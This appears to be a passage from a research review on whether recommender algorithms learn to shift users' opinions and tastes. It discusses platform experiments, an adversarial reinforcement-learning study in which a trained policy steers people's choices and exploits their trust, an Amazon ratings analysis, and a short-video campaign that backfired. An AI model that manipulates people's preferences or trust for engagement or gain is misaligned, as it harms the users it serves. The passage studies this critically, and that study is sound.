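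| X, 2023 | 4,965 | About seven weeks | Algorithmic and chronological feeds | 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none when switched off |
| Twitter, 2023 | 806 | Two weeks, with up to four surveys each | First ten tweets from each feed | Worse feelings about the opposing side just after reading |

In three of the YouTube experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four took the same side as the previous video, and in the slanted version three did. The slanted version moved liberals' choices 6 percentage points towards their own side and conservatives' choices 12 points. Attitudes hardly changed, and Liu and colleagues found significant shifts in only two groups, both in the same experiment, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments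 were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme changed their views no more than sequences that stayed equally extreme.

The slant had larger effects on viewing time. In one experiment, it added 7.3 minutes for moderates who started with a liberal video, and in another it cut 4.9 minutes for moderates who started with a conservative one. This supports Freitas-Groff, because a recommender rewarded for viewing time would detect these immediate reactions long before any change of opinion.

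But a recommender gains from changes in what people click on, which can happen without any change in their opinions. Someone could come to like angry videos about the minimum wage and still want the same minimum wage. None of the four studies measured whether people clicked differently on the same set of items after the experiment.

The averages could also hide a susceptible minority. If 2% of the participants had moved halfway across the attitude scale, the average would have shifted by only 0.01, half the smallest effect the YouTube experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out either such a group or effects that build up over months or years.

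### Switching an algorithm on and off

The X experiment suggests why the Meta experiments found so little. Gauthier and colleagues note that another Meta experiment replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which lowered engagement and changed the political content people saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In the X experiment, the same switch also had no detectable effect on the attitudes of the 76% of participants who were already using the algorithmic feed. But among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the two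 parties did not change.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and people who switch it off keep following the accounts they found through it. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. Finding no effect from switching off an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it never influenced anyone. This explanation is uncertain because people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who keep the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference, but the groups may differ in unrecorded ways.

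A platform that measured opinions directly could detect a shift of 0.12 standard deviations with about 1,100 people per arm. Detecting the same shift through clicks could take far more data. If a shift of one full standard deviation raised the probability of clicking on a conservative post from 0.40 to 0.45, a shift of 0.12 would raise it to 0.406. Detecting that increase would take about 105,000 observations per arm.

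Working out which posts caused the change is harder. If 1,000 posts over the seven weeks contributed equally, detecting a single post's effect on one later click would take about 100 billion observations per arm. Pooling similar posts and counting more of the later clicks would greatly reduce that number. Still, an influence that is easy to measure after seven weeks can be very hard to learn one recommendation at a time. The new follows could make learning easier because a platform records them immediately. A learner with a good estimate of their value could encourage follows without waiting for people's opinions to change.

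### Whether the algorithms sought these effects

The experiment does not show that X's algorithm learned to change opinions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm could be choosing many of its posts because they attract engagement now. If conservative activists write such posts, the change in opinion is a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't vary how far ahead the algorithm optimises.

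The pattern in the Twitter audit looks even more like the strategy for the partisan user. The algorithm raised the share of political tweets from the opposing side from 11% to 16%, and the share expressing hostility to the other side from 38% to 46%. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading the tweets it selected.

Tampering with the partisan user, however, reduces clicks at first. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets mainly by engagement, so it may have chosen hostile tweets because people react to them. If the algorithm showed hostile tweets even when it predicted more immediate engagement from other tweets, and stopped doing so when engineers retrained it with a shorter horizon, that would be evidence of a learned strategy. The audit measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so it does not show whether the hostility lasted.

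Null results are just as limited as evidence about what a learner could find. They compare a few feeds that nobody had optimised for changing attitudes, whereas a learner could search for the items that move each person most. For example, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's own algorithm on or off had no effect on affective polarisation, meaning how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. But they cite an experiment in which other researchers did affect it with a fairly simple change to the ranking, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed.

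### Policies trained to influence people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested how well a policy can influence people when that is its explicit objective. They recorded people doing simple tasks under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices, and tested the adversary on new people. They trained it on the first network because training it on people directly would have been too slow and required too many samples.

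In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would carry a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. It still got 157 people to choose its target square 70% of the time. It tended to put rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square.

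In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual. It still raised the average number of errors over 350 rounds modestly, from 9.5 to 11.7. A recommender also controls the order in which people see items.

The third task came closest to tampering. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to give the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first and far less later, giving up early income to make people more trusting. It earned significantly more than an opponent that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the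 gap.

These results count against the premise that people are too hard to change for an algorithm to benefit from trying. They also show that a learner can find a way to influence people using records of behavior that nobody was trying to influence. In the task with the squares, the adversary steered the model's choices to the target 76.4% of the time, and it lost only part of that influence with real people.

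But the tasks were much easier than recommendation. The adversary had only two to five options at each step, and in two of the tasks it controlled people's rewards directly. A recommender can't decide how much someone enjoys a video, though it can choose when to show one it expects them to enjoy. The stakes were also small, at one cent per reward or unit of money. The tests measured behaviour during a short task rather than lasting tastes.

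The adversary also needed an accurate model of the people it was steering. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a separate adversary against a Q-learning program, and it steered that program to the target square 73.4% of the time. When they used the same adversary against the model of human choice, the rate fell to 58.1%. Strategies that work on a recommender's simulated users may similarly fail on real ones.

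### Rising barriers to changing taste on Amazon

Changes in data from real platforms can resemble a learned strategy but have other possible causes. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) tested the theory that companies make users more predictable by making it harder for them to change their tastes. He used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from about 15 million users, covering 1998 to 2018.

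Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. It estimates a user's preference for a category, such as thrillers, by adding up their book ratings, with more weight on books that fit the category. It then sets thresholds two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average. When the user's preference falls from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, the barrier is the sum of the preference values in between. Someone who loses interest in thrillers but rates many more of them in the process therefore has a high barrier.

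After adjusting for how many books people rated, the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the 20 years. One would expect this rise if Amazon's recommender had learned to hold people to their old tastes, but also if a myopic recommender had become better at finding books similar to those people already liked. Amazon's recommender began with a method of the second kind, so incidental drift is the simpler explanation, if recommendations caused the rise at all.

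The recommendations may not have caused the rise in the barrier. The data contain ratings, not recommendations, and people rate books partly to help other shoppers. The rise could reflect changes in the books on sale or in the people who post ratings. The measure also covers only about 50,000 very active users whose tastes changed in the required way, so it would miss anyone the recommender had kept from changing their tastes at all. Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" and calls for measures that can compare commercial and non-commercial systems. If the barrier rose just as fast on a non-commercial site, a commercial motive would be a less likely explanation.

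### A campaign that outlasted itself

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) draws on a randomised experiment. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran a week-long campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Each user in the treatment group could receive at most one reminder through the boost. The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them in the treatment group, during the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards.

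The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. The treatment group used the app 14.75% more at night during the campaign and 2.18% more overall. Overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference became undetectable. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender changed more than the users did. They suggest that it had been showing some people too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it, and that the campaign forced it to explore and learn from their responses. After the boost ended, it recommended more from categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds, such as games and anime. Users also became more likely to watch what it recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern across categories. It might have done so if the reminders had acted as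 advertisements for celebrity content. Use of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

If this account is right, the recommender discovered tastes that people already had, so the experiment is not an example of tampering. But it shows how someone outside the learning algorithm can supply exploration that the algorithm lacks. A campaign could likewise give a recommender its first evidence about a strategy for changing users, even if everyone involved intended to help those users.

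But the evidence doesn't rule out that the users changed. The share of celebrity videos in recommendations rose by only about 0.6% of its earlier level after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the recommender mainly discovered that users liked celebrities. The effect on night use also outlasted the effect on overall use. The recommender may have learned what to show people at night, or people may have got into the habit of staying up. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would not change recommendations across so many categories. But it might if more people were awake at 3 a.m. and the recommender learned from what they watched then.

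The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The estimates imply that, among people who received a reminder because of the boost, night use nearly doubled during the campaign after a single video of under 30 seconds. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

A repeat of the experiment could separate the two explanations by preventing the recommender from learning from the campaign for a random half of the treatment group. If those users still stayed up later for weeks, the campaign would have changed the users themselves. If only the other half did, the lasting effect would have come from what the recommender learned.
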